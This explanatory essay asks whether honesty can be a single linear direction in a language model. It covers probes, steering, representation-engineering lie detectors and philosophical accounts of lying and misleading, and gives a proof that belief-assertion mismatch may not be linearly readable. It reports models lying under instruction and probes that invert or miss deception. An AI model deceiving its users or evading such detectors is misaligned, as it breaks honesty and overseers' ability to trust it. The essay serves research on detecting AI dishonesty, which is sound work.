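# Can a single linear direction represent honesty in a language model?

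## What does it mean to say that honesty is a direction?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers, and since the early 2020s researchers have searched those numbers for patterns that go with honesty. One proposed pattern is an honesty direction, a single fixed vector such that the model's internal state lies further along it when the model is honest than when it is not. Such a vector could work as a lie detector that does not rely on the model's own words, and perhaps also as a way to make the model more honest. Whether one exists depends a good deal on which of several claims "honesty is a direction" stands for.

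### Activations, scores and steering

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, usually thousands of them, called an activation. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. An activation's score on a direction is the dot product of the two, which is computed by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products.

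In a toy model with three numbers per activation, the candidate honesty direction might be $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The activation $(2, -1, 3)$ then scores $0.6 \times 2 + 0 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6$, and the activation $(1, 4, -0.5)$ scores $0.6 + 0 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The middle number never affects the score because $v$ has a zero there.

A linear probe adds a threshold. With the threshold at 2, the toy probe classifies the first activation as honest and the second as dishonest. In practice, researchers fit the weights and the threshold to labelled examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a wave of research using probes between 2016 and 2019, much of it on whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic category or sentence length.

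Steering changes the activation while the model runs. Adding $2v$ to the second activation gives $(2.2, 4, 1.1)$, which scores 2.2 and crosses the threshold. Because $v$ has length 1, adding $2v$ always raises the score by exactly 2. Whether this changes what the model writes has to be tested by experiment.

To judge a direction, researchers often report its AUROC, the chance that a random honest case scores above a random dishonest one. Suppose two honest assertions score 3.6 and 1.0, and two dishonest ones score 1.5 and 0.2. Three of the four honest–dishonest pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold used to classify assertions, so a probe with a high AUROC can still classify badly. If every score rose by 5 in a new setting, the AUROC would stay at 0.75, but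 a threshold of 2 chosen beforehand would class all four assertions as honest.

### The honesty direction of 2023

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) described a method for extracting an honesty direction. They took true statements from an existing dataset and ran each one through a chat model twice. One prompt asked the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other asked it to pretend to be a dishonest person. In both runs, the researchers supplied the same true statement as the model's reply. At each token of the statement, they recorded the activations from both runs and subtracted one from the other. The subtraction should largely cancel whatever the runs have in common, such as topic and grammar, and leave the effect of the instruction.

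They then looked for what the differences share using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the axis along which a set of points varies most. Before running PCA, they flipped the sign of every second difference. PCA measures spread around the average, so without the flips, a component that pointed the same way in every difference would be absorbed into the average. They call the leading axis the reading vector, and there is one for each layer. Sets of 5 to 128 examples were typically enough.

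On held-out statements, the score identified which instruction the model had received more than 90% of the time. Zou and colleagues also tested the score when no instruction mentioned honesty. When asked what it would tell the police after killing someone, the model claimed self-defence, and its scores were visibly different from those in a case where it admitted copying a friend's homework. To build a working lie detector, they summed the scores, with the sign reversed, over the middle 20 layers, so the detector strictly uses 20 directions, one per layer.

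The detector responded to deliberate falsehoods, but also to hallucinations (confident inventions) and to phrases in which the model was considering the consequences of lying. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that the vectors correspond to dishonest thought, but conceded that it complicates lie detection. The hallucinations fit awkwardly with the paper's own definitions. It defines truthfulness as agreement between what a model asserts and the facts, and honesty as consistency between what the model asserts and what it believes. (Wider notions of honesty also rule out misleading people with true statements.) A model that invents a date may have no contrary belief about the date, in which case it is untruthful without being dishonest. The extraction method also labelled examples by the instruction the model was given, without measuring what the model believed.

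The steering experiments added the honesty vector to a model's activations, or subtracted it, to see whether the model's behaviour changed. The model correctly named Everest as the world's highest mountain, but after the experimenters subtracted the vector, it placed the highest mountain in the United States. When a model was instructed to lie, adding the vector made it give the right answer again. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the experimenters used vectors from a slightly different pair of prompts, which asked for a truthful or an untruthful answer. Adding the fixed reading vector raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 31.0% to 34.1%, and that of the 13-billion version from 35.9% to 42.4%. A variant called the contrast vector raised accuracy further, to 47.9% and 54.0%, but this method computes a new vector for every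 input, so its success is weak evidence for one fixed direction. TruthfulQA also measures whether answers match the facts, not whether they match what the model believes.

### Strong and weak versions of the hypothesis

The expectation that something like honesty might lie along a direction comes from the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, described neural networks as representing features of their input as directions in activation space, a feature being roughly any property that the network keeps track of. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write the idea as a sum:

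$$h(x) \approx \rho_1(x)\,w_1 + \rho_2(x)\,w_2 + \dots + \rho_d(x)\,w_d$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is the amount of feature $j$ (such as being in French or mentioning a dog) in that input, and $w_j$ is the feature's direction. The main argument for expecting activations to be sums of feature directions is that most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, and sums of vectors are the natural format for those.

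Elhage and colleagues stressed that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear. Under the hypothesis, honesty could therefore be a complicated property of the text that earlier layers compute and a later activation represents as an amount along one vector. A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so the presence of one feature slightly shifts the scores on others. Even a genuine honesty direction might therefore respond a little to things other than honesty.

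*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form holds that networks represent all their features as directions, and the weak form holds that they represent some of them that way. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and later wished the essay's title had simply called the strong form wrong. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) collects concrete counterexamples to the strong form. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that such a feature can still count as linear because it lies in a plane. Honesty could likewise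 have a linear representation that no single direction captures.

We can't conclude much about honesty from either form of the hypothesis. The strong form would help if it were true and if honesty were one of the model's features. The weak form is compatible with any result. Lee and colleagues complain that a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the failed feature was not one of the "some".

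### What a testable claim has to fix

Lee and colleagues propose to replace the general hypothesis with local claims about one feature at a time. A claim has to name a model $M$, a location $l$ inside it (such as a layer and token position), a feature with a rule $y(x)$ for labelling inputs, and a distribution $D$ of inputs on which to test it. The feature is then linearly represented if some weights $W$ and offset $b$ satisfy

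$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

This means that a linear readout of the activation predicts the label with an average error $\ell$ no larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ set in advance. $W$ can have many rows, but for a single honesty direction it must have just one, which makes the readout an ordinary linear probe.

Each of these items can change the conclusion. Researchers probing a network that plays the board game Othello got 62 to 75% accuracy when they classified stones as black or white, but 99% when they classified them as "mine" or "yours". The choice of inputs matters too. A well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

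Zou and colleagues' result looks narrower when restated in this form. The feature is which of two instructions came before the text, and the inputs are short true statements. Accuracy above 90% is good evidence of a linear representation of that feature on those inputs. Extending this conclusion to honesty requires a further argument that the instruction label and the honesty label agree, including on inputs quite unlike those in the experiment.

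### Reading a feature and using it

The inequality above covers only reading, while the second part of the definition covers use. To test use, we alter an activation from which the feature can be read in a specified way, for example by adding a multiple of the direction, and then let the model continue. The model uses the representation if its output changes as it should for an input with the altered feature. Lee and colleagues treat reading and use as logically distinct claims, since reading concerns how the input shapes the activation and use concerns how the activation shapes the output.

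The direction that detects a feature can differ from the direction that adds it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates the geometry with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not at right angles. With made-up numbers, suppose the model represents "cat" as $(1, 0)$ and "happy" as $(1, 1)$. The probe $(1, -1)$ detects "cat" without interference from "happy", because it scores 1 on the cat vector and 0 on the happy vector. "Cat" contributes nothing to the second coordinate, so the probe uses that coordinate only to cancel out "happy". But adding $(1, -1)$ to the activation to steer the model also lowers "happy" by one full unit, as measured by the "happy" probe, $(0, 1)$. The vector that adds "cat" and nothing else is $(1, 0)$.

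Yao and colleagues generalize this point, arguing that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. If we rescale a coordinate so that its values double, the steering vector's entry for that coordinate must also double to have the same effect, while the probe's weight must halve to give the same score.

Experiments show that a direction can be good for detecting a concept but have little effect on the model's behaviour. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant a described situation is. The direction from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a probe, classified situations most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this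 mismatch and its reverse in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, altering the activations for individual objects could flip the model's answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same places, but those activations had no causal influence on the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a probe much closer to honesty. It reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, while the model is instructed to judge factual statements wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of vectors from a large dictionary. They ranked the dictionary's entries twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's True/False answer depended on them. Only 22 entries appeared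 in the top 200 of both rankings, though 2 to 3 would be expected by chance. Deleting shared entries flipped between 13 and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting entries that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random entries flipped 1%. When they ranked the entries on half the data and tested on the other half, shared entries flipped 12% and probe-only entries 8.5%, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The deletions also did not make the model more honest. In one batch they mainly pushed it towards answering False, changing 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True.

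Successful steering is also limited evidence, because a vector that changes behaviour when added may play little part in the model's normal working. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend two further experiments: removing the activity along the direction to see whether the behaviour weakens, then restoring that activity to see whether the behaviour recovers. For honesty itself, they reported reading and steering experiments.

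### The question in exact form

An assertion is honest here if the model believes it and dishonest if it does not. Honesty is a direction at a given layer of a model to the extent that a single vector passes two tests. The first is whether honest assertions reliably score higher on the vector than dishonest ones across many kinds of situation, with and without instructions to lie. The second is whether moving the activation along the vector changes whether the model asserts what it believes, without changing its beliefs.

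## What kind of property is honesty?

Under the working definition, an assertion is honest if the speaker believes it, whether or not it is true. The philosopher Christian Miller illustrates the distinction in *Honesty and Radically Opposing Views* (2021), a post on a Cardiff University blog. Samantha, a member of the Flat Earth Society, sincerely believes that the Earth is flat and says so when a friend asks. Miller sees no failure of honesty in this, though perhaps one of open-mindedness or wisdom. In another version, Samantha wants to keep her belief secret, so she tells the friend that the Earth is round. Her statement is true, but she is being dishonest. Miller also imagines a leader of the society who privately believes that the Earth is round but tells the members that it is flat, which is both dishonest and false. The remaining combination, an assertion that is both honest and true,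 is the ordinary case of a speaker who believes that the Earth is round and says so.

| Speaker | Assertion | True? | Does the speaker believe it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speaker | "The Earth is round" | Yes | Yes | Truthful and honest |
| Samantha, hiding her view | "The Earth is round" | Yes | No | Truthful but dishonest |
| Samantha, speaking openly | "The Earth is flat" | No | Yes | Untruthful but honest |
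| The society's leader | "The Earth is flat" | No | No | Untruthful and dishonest |

An honest speaker and a dishonest one can say the same sentence, so honesty can't be a feature of a sentence's content alone, such as its truth or plausibility. A direction that responds only to content therefore can't represent honesty. Some other direction still could, because a language model computes each activation from all the text so far, and the same sentence can have different activations after different prompts, as in Zou and colleagues' extraction method.

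A truth detector could still be mistaken for an honesty detector. Suppose a model has correct beliefs about 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions and makes one assertion about each, some honest and some not. When its belief is correct, the honest answer is also the true one. A perfect truth detector would therefore classify 95 of the assertions correctly as honest or dishonest, even though it responds only to truth. It would misclassify the other five, where the model's belief is wrong. To distinguish honesty from truth, researchers need assertions about questions on which the model is mistaken.

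Samantha's claim that the Earth is round also shows that a lie can be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) breaks the traditional definition of lying into four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but says he is in the cemetery, where Gris turns out to be. Ibbieta lied under the traditional definition. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, instead defines lying as saying something one knows to be untrue, and would describe such a speaker as attempting to lie. Ibbieta's mental state would have been the same wherever Gris really was, so the definition based on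 belief is more useful for detecting lies from a speaker's internal state.

Sincerity is harder to distinguish from honesty. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, use the word only for the open and authentic expression of a state of mind. They think an assertion is usually honest if and only if it is sincere, and the two coincide in the four cases about the Earth. But someone who keeps a promise grudgingly has acted honestly, and sincerity has little to do with it. People can also be dishonest while saying something sincere, if they say it to mislead.

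### Saying only what one believes

AI researchers often use "honesty" to mean only that a system's statements match its beliefs. Owain Evans and colleagues defined it this way in 2021, in a definition that Nejati-Mehr and colleagues quote: if an AI system states something, it believes it. Truthfulness instead requires that what the system states is true.

A model that invents a date may not believe that the date is wrong. In that case, it hasn't lied, and it isn't dishonest by Zou and colleagues' definition. But it still violates Evans and colleagues' condition, because it has stated something that it doesn't believe. Miller similarly considers it a clear failure of honesty, separate from lying, when people make things up to suit themselves without caring whether they are true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting. So when Zou and colleagues' detector responded to hallucinations,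 it may have been wrong by their own definition but correct by Evans and colleagues'.

Other researchers define honesty more broadly still. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) collects a range of definitions, including one that treats honesty as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness. The survey's own definition requires a model to recognise what it knows and what it doesn't, and to faithfully express what it knows. A confident guess fails the first requirement even if it is right. A direction for honesty in this sense would have to respond to unacknowledged ignorance as well as to lies.

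Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a standard for AI systems. They worried that a system under pressure to be honest might come to believe whatever it would benefit from saying. It would then still count as honest, but its listeners would be no better informed. They also worried about negligent falsehoods, which are false statements that the system believes but should have recognised as probably wrong. The first worry is also why a steering test for honesty has to leave the model's beliefs unchanged.

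### Misleading without lying

In a well-known example from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay (1981), a speaker satisfies the conditional but still looks dishonest. John and Mary have recently started going out, and Valentino is Mary's ex-boyfriend. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino this week. She answers, "Valentino's been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks." That is true, and she believes it, but she had a date with Valentino the night before.

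Mary hasn't lied on the traditional definition, because she said nothing she believed to be false. Philosophers call this kind of misleading statement a palter or a false implicature. If John infers that she hasn't seen Valentino, he will have a belief that contradicts hers. Her belief conflicts with what she is trying to convey, not with what she literally says.

A small change in wording can turn a misleading statement into a lie. Barber imagines a speaker who wants people to think she grew up an orphan. She tells them that when she was two, her parents went to the top of their high-rise and jumped. Both parents are alive, and they were jumping on a trampoline on the roof. If she had said that they jumped *off* the building, she would have been lying.

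Philosophers disagree about how much the difference between lying and misleading matters. Jennifer Saul argues that a lie and a carefully misleading truth can have the same motive and outcome and differ only in method, which she considers morally irrelevant. She concludes that a person who needs to deceive someone may as well lie. Barber agrees that it matters little whether the speaker states a falsehood outright or hints at it. But he thinks method can matter, since asking for a neighbour's bicycle is different from taking it in the night, even if the motive and outcome are the same. He proposes a category of communicative dishonesty, which covers falsehoods that a speaker states or insinuates, but not every attempt to cause a false belief.

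If Barber is right, the natural category for honesty researchers to study is wider than lying but narrower than deception. A direction could detect an answer like Mary's if it tracked whether the model's belief matches the message it is trying to convey, but not if it tracked only whether the belief matches the literal content of the sentence. Experiments are needed to determine whether models process lies and misleading truths in similar ways.

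### A virtue of the speaker

Miller's account covers misleading as well as lying. His 2021 book defines honesty as the virtue of being disposed "to not distort the facts as the agent sees them", and *Intellectual Honesty and Intellectual Transparency* starts from this definition. Distorting the facts means presenting things to others as being a certain way when one doesn't think they are. Mary does this on purpose, so she falls short of honesty.

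The bigger change is that honesty is now a property of the speaker rather than of any single assertion. In Orbiter's interview *The Neglected Virtue*, Miller says that a virtue is a disposition rather than a one-off action, and that an honest person is honest in the courtroom, at the bar, in the office and at home. Miller also holds that the virtue requires good motives, such as duty or concern for others, so someone who tells the truth purely out of self-interest doesn't show it.

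The virtue of honesty that Miller describes is a lasting trait. An honest person still has it when asleep, and a habitual liar can make an honest remark without having it. If a direction in a language model represented this virtue, a score on it would have to measure something lasting about the model, even when the model asserts nothing. A probe could sort individual assertions perfectly without providing any information about that trait.

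Dougherty (2024), in *Honesty and the Truth*, objects to Miller's phrase "as the agent sees them." He accepts that an honest assertion can be false and that a true one can be dishonest. But he argues that honest acts aim at the truth, because a speaker who doesn't intend to express the truth isn't being honest. He compares this to belief, which also aims at the truth. The best beliefs are true, so by the same reasoning, ideally honest acts express what is true. Dougherty adds that we care about other people's honesty mainly because we want to learn about the world, and only partly because we want to know what they think.

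On Dougherty's account, Samantha can be completely honest, meaning as honest as she is able to be, when she says that the Earth is flat. She can't be ideally honest until she changes her mind. This restores the link between honesty and truth, but only for ideal honesty. One could reply, as Miller would, that Samantha's shortcoming is one of knowledge. Dougherty's account gives the same results as a belief-based account when sorting honest assertions from dishonest ones.

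### Rules and listeners

Nathan Robert Howard and Nick Laskowski, in *Honesty and Bad Faith* (2026), understand honesty through the norms of games and dishonesty as a kind of cheating. A University of Maryland notice about the paper, *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026), summarizes acting honestly as "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow". On this view, activities such as asserting, promising and playing cards have norms, and an unspoken agreement to keep those norms entitles participants to some trust. People act honestly when they live up to that trust by following the norms, and dishonestly when they violate it by culpably breaking them.

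On this account, a mismatch between statement and belief can be excusable. *Honesty and Trust* (Stairs, 2024) gives the example of Fran, who has a raging migraine when a casual acquaintance asks her in a grocery store how she is. She says "Fine" without believing it, but the customs of polite conversation let people set aside the usual rule of assertion here, so she hasn't violated any trust her acquaintance was entitled to.

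Bluffing in poker raises the same issue with higher stakes. A player who bluffs intends to deceive the others about the strength of a hand. If we treat the bluff as an assertion, it breaks the norm that people believe what they assert. But poker calls for bluffing, so the other players have no complaint, although they would if the player had stacked the deck. This example adds to the Valentino case by showing that an intention to deceive doesn't settle whether someone is being dishonest, because we also need to know which activity's rules apply.

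Sometimes more than one set of norms applies to an act. Howard and Laskowski describe an accountant at a business that is falsifying its books. The boss asks the accountant to lie to the auditors, and the accountant promises to do so and keeps the promise. The accountant has been honest with the boss by the norms of promising, but dishonest with the auditors by the norms of assertion. Lying to the auditors and keeping the promise are the same act, so the act can't be simply honest or simply dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues agree, and think that any account that treats honesty as a property of an act taken alone will struggle with this case.

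In their own example, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues keep the norms fixed and vary the listener. Moritz, Bella and Kin often go climbing together, and Bella is always 15 minutes late. Moritz and Kin have recently discussed what to do about it. With all three present, Moritz says that they will meet at 16.15. Kin understands that he means 16.30, as Moritz intended, but Bella thinks he means 16.15. Moritz made one assertion under one set of norms, yet he was honest with Kin and dishonest with Bella. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that honesty is a three-place relation between an act, a set of norms and a member of the audience.

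Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also find Howard and Laskowski's definition too closely tied to what people owe each other. A businessman who points out a contract error in his own favour may go beyond anything his partner was entitled to expect, yet he still seems especially honest. Someone who lies to a murderer about where a victim is hiding isn't to blame, but has still been dishonest. A person who cheats at solitaire may be dishonest with themselves, although no one else's trust is at stake. The researchers therefore define an act as honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together, which makes honesty a matter of degree.

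Nejati-Mehr and colleagues equate honesty in conversation with following the philosopher Paul Grice's Cooperative Principle (1975), under which speakers should contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. When the purpose is to share information, speakers should say what they believe on adequate evidence, and be relevant, clear and informative enough. When persecutors who met St Athanasius on a river asked him where Athanasius was, he is said to have answered "Not far away" and rowed past them. He said only what he believed, but much less than they needed to know. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues count him as dishonest, though less so than an outright liar.

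They also require the speaker to consider what is at stake for the listener. Norma has read the weather report and justifiably believes that it won't rain, though she knows she is sometimes wrong. If Bob only wants to know whether to take an umbrella on a short walk, she can honestly say that it won't rain. If he is about to set out on a hike that rain would make dangerous, the same statement would not be fully honest, because she has reason to think he wouldn't rely on it if he knew how strong her evidence was. Her sentence, belief and evidence are the same in both cases, and only Bob's situation differs.

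### What a direction would have to track

Researchers would look for different properties depending on which account they use, and some of the accounts conflict. By Evans and colleagues' definition, Fran's "Fine" is dishonest and Mary's answer about Valentino is not. By Howard and Laskowski's account, Mary's answer is dishonest and Fran's is not. A direction that classified both cases correctly under one account would misclassify both under the other. Researchers therefore have to specify which kind of honesty a candidate direction is supposed to represent before they can conclude that it has failed.

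The three-place account is especially hard to fit to a single direction. Suppose a language model posts Moritz's message in a group chat, after a private exchange with Kin that explains it. At a given layer and token, the model has one activation, and a direction gives it one score. But the message is honest towards Kin and dishonest towards Bella, so one score can't correctly classify it for both. Researchers could avoid the problem by considering one listener at a time. For instance, they could test whether a vector separates messages that are honest towards the person who will rely on them from messages that are not. This fixes the listener, one of the three places, and leaves a simpler relation for the direction to represent.

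A relation can hold entirely between parts of one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives the example of having longer legs than arms, which would also be true of a perfect duplicate of the person. Being an uncle is different, because it depends on other people. Honesty in the narrow sense could be internal to a model in the way that having longer legs than arms is internal to a person. If the model represents both what it believes and what it is about to assert, later layers could compute whether the two match. What counts as a model's belief is a difficult question in its own right.

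Audiences and norms are outside the model. Two copies of a model that receive the same text compute the same activations, so any direction gives them the same score. Suppose both are negotiating to sell a company and invent a rival offer. One is in a training game where everyone expects bluffs, and the other is dealing with a real buyer who doesn't, but the text doesn't show which is which. On Howard and Laskowski's account, inventing the offer would plausibly be dishonest in the real sale but not in the game. No direction could reflect that difference. At most, a direction could track how the model represents its situation, and a model that mistook the real sale for a game might have the internal state of a fair player while deceiving the buyer.

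How much this limits a detector depends on whether honesty is determined by the facts about the audience or by the speaker's beliefs about the audience. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues give a mixed answer. They describe a Greek general, Orelia, who tells her king that they will win a battle because her oracle has told her so. Without her knowledge, the king has lost faith in oracles. She is still honest, because she believes that he would want to rely on one. That condition concerns only Orelia's beliefs, so a direction could in principle track its counterpart in a model. But their general definition appeals to objective reasons for trust, which are those a fully informed bystander would take into account, and a model may not represent them. Dougherty's ideal honesty similarly depends in part on what is actually true, while a model's activations can contain only its estimate of that.

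A direction can miss even facts about the speaker's own mind if they are in the past. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues imagine a detective, Cooper, who wants to infiltrate a flat-earth society that uses an accurate lie detector on new members. He takes a pill that makes him believe, for one evening, that the Earth is flat. He then tells the society that the Earth is obviously flat, and he passes the test because he believes it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues regard the statement as an honest step in a dishonest plan. A direction that tracked whether his assertion matched his belief at that moment would correctly register a match but would not detect the plan.

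The wider accounts also make it harder to label examples for an experiment. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would harm her client isn't being dishonest, because her role permits and even requires it. People use chatbots as research assistants, legal advisers, therapists and friends, sometimes in the same conversation, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that chatbots have no settled role that determines which norms apply. They also hold that honesty makes sense only for systems we can appropriately trust, rather than merely rely on as we do an alarm clock. On their account, an AI system designed to have no agency could be neither honest nor dishonest. Researchers who wanted to find a direction for this kind of honesty would first have to decide what role the model was playing and whether the concept of honesty applied to it.

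Honesty in the narrow sense is the most promising candidate for a single direction because labeling it requires only the model's belief and its assertion. It is also the least demanding kind of honesty, and even a perfect detector for it would not flag Mary's answer about Valentino.

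## Can a relation be read from a single direction?

Even in the narrow sense, honesty is a relation between what the model believes and what it asserts. A score on a direction is a single number computed from one activation. Honesty's dependence on two things rules out an honesty direction only under an extra assumption about what the activation contains, as a small example shows.

### Four cases

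For a claim such as "Paris is in France", let $b = +1$ if the model believes the claim and $b = -1$ if it believes the claim is false. Let $a = +1$ if the model asserts the claim and $a = -1$ if it denies it. The model is honest when $a = b$, so honesty is the product $ab$, which is $+1$ when the model is honest and $-1$ when it is dishonest. Dishonesty is the exclusive-or (XOR) of belief and assertion, because it occurs when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is positive.

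Now suppose the activation carries belief along one direction $u$ and assertion along another direction $v$, and nothing else that varies:

$$x = c + b\,u + a\,v$$

The score on any candidate direction is then $\gamma + \beta b + \alpha a$, where $\beta$ and $\alpha$ measure how strongly the score depends on belief and on assertion, and $\gamma$ is a constant.

| Belief $b$ | Assertion $a$ | Honest? | Score |
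|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Yes | $\gamma + \beta + \alpha$ |
| −1 | −1 | Yes | $\gamma - \beta - \alpha$ |
| +1 | −1 | No | $\gamma + \beta - \alpha$ |
| −1 | +1 | No | $\gamma - \beta + \alpha$ |

The two honest scores add up to $2\gamma$, and so do the two dishonest scores. For a linear probe with threshold $t$ to classify all four cases correctly, both honest scores would have to be above $t$ and both dishonest scores below $t$. The honest scores would then add up to more than $2t$ and the dishonest scores to less than $2t$. Since the two sums are equal, no linear probe in any direction can classify all four cases correctly.

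A probe can still get three of the four cases right. With $\beta = \alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the honest cases score 2 and −2, and both dishonest cases score 0. A threshold of 1 then misclassifies only the honest denial. If the four cases are equally common, the accuracy is 75%, the best possible. However, the AUROC is 0.5 for every direction. The two honest scores are equally far from $\gamma$ on opposite sides, and so are the two dishonest scores. So if one honest score is higher than one dishonest score, the other honest score is lower than the other dishonest score.

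The 75% limit depends on the mix of examples. If honest denials made up only 1% of a dataset, the same probe would be 99% accurate, and a researcher could easily mistake it for an honesty detector.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) ran this example as an experiment, embedding two inputs of $\pm 1$ in a 64-dimensional space and labelling each point by whether the inputs matched. A linear probe was 50.1% accurate, while a quadratic probe, which can also use products of pairs of coordinates, was 100% accurate. The linear probe fell short of 75% because neither input is correlated with the label on balanced data, so ordinary fitting pushes both weights towards zero.

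Although no single line works, belief and assertion together still determine honesty, so a nonlinear readout of the plane containing $u$ and $v$ recovers it. Language models use some features that need a plane, such as the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, showed by intervening on the activations that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use this circle to do arithmetic with days. A model could likewise represent belief and assertion along separate directions and combine them only when a later layer uses the result.

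### Adding the product

The proof depends on the assumption that only belief and assertion vary in the activation. Suppose an earlier layer has already compared them and stored the result along a third direction $w$:

$$x = c + b\,u + a\,v + ab\,w$$

As long as $w$ doesn't lie in the plane of $u$ and $v$, some direction is perpendicular to both but not to $w$. The score along that direction depends only on $ab$, so one threshold classifies all four cases correctly and the AUROC is 1. Honesty is still relational, but the activation now contains the result of the comparison.

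The comparison is easy for a network to compute. Between their linear steps, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two ReLU units are enough, because

$$ab = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b) - 1$$

When $a$ and $b$ match, one unit outputs 2 and the other 0, so the result is 1. When they differ, both units output 0 and the result is −1.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a comparison that became linearly readable partway through a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family. When the prompt stated a yes-or-no fact outright, a probe could read it by layer 4. In another task, where the model had to work the fact out from a comparison in the prompt, the probe performed at chance through layer 16 before its AUROC rose to 1.

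Some experiments can't detect a product direction even if one exists. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also tested two small language models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, and found that XOR again required a quadratic classifier. But the classifier's only inputs were the scores that other probes gave to the simpler properties, so it couldn't use the rest of the activation. The result confirms the proof about $b$ and $a$ but leaves open whether the models represented the product of $b$ and $a$ elsewhere in the activation.

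### Training with only one belief

Researchers often build honesty datasets from claims that the model correctly represents as true. In the example, this means $b = +1$ throughout, so on every training example the model is honest exactly when it asserts the claim.

Suppose again that the activation carries only $b$ and $a$. Only $a$ varies in the training data, so the probe learns $a$ and gets an AUROC of 1. If we then test it on claims the model believes are false, it scores every honest response (a denial) below every dishonest one (an assertion), so the AUROC is 0. Probes have inverted like this in experiments on real language models. A perfect result on the original dataset doesn't rule this out, even if the researcher holds out examples for testing, because belief doesn't vary in those either.

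### Degrees of belief

Beliefs and assertions both come in degrees. Let $p$ be the model's actual confidence in a claim and $q$ the confidence it states. If the activation carries $p$ and $q$ on separate directions, the score along some direction is $q - p$, because subtraction is linear. A model that is 60% confident but states 90% confidence scores +0.3. It scores −0.3 if it states 30%, and 0 if it states its confidence accurately.

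This direction contains everything we need to judge whether a report is honest, and it doesn't require a product. But honest reports fall in the middle, between overclaiming at one end and underclaiming at the other. A linear probe has only one threshold, so it can separate overclaiming from everything else, but isolating the honest reports takes two thresholds or the absolute value $|q - p|$. The same is true in the all-or-nothing example, where $a - b$ is 0 in both honest cases, +2 for one kind of lie and −2 for the other.

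The AUROC now depends on which kind of dishonesty is more common. Suppose low scores count as honest and 80% of the dishonest reports are overclaims. An honest report then scores lower than 80% of the dishonest ones, so the AUROC is 0.8. With equal numbers of overclaims and underclaims, the AUROC falls to 0.5, even though the direction and the model are the same. In steering, the correction has to depend on how large the mismatch already is. Moving the activation by −0.3 would correct the first overclaim, but it would make a model that honestly reports 90% confidence report 60% instead.

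*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) found that a single direction controls how much uncertainty a model expresses. The researchers compared this with semantic uncertainty, which estimates how unsure the model is from how much its answers vary in meaning. Combining high semantic uncertainty with low expressed uncertainty detected hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone. Adjusting the activations along the direction improved the agreement between the two measures by 28.4%. The method looks only for overclaiming, not for cases where the model expresses less confidence than it has. The result is evidence of a direction for stated confidence, which is only one of the two quantities the method compares.

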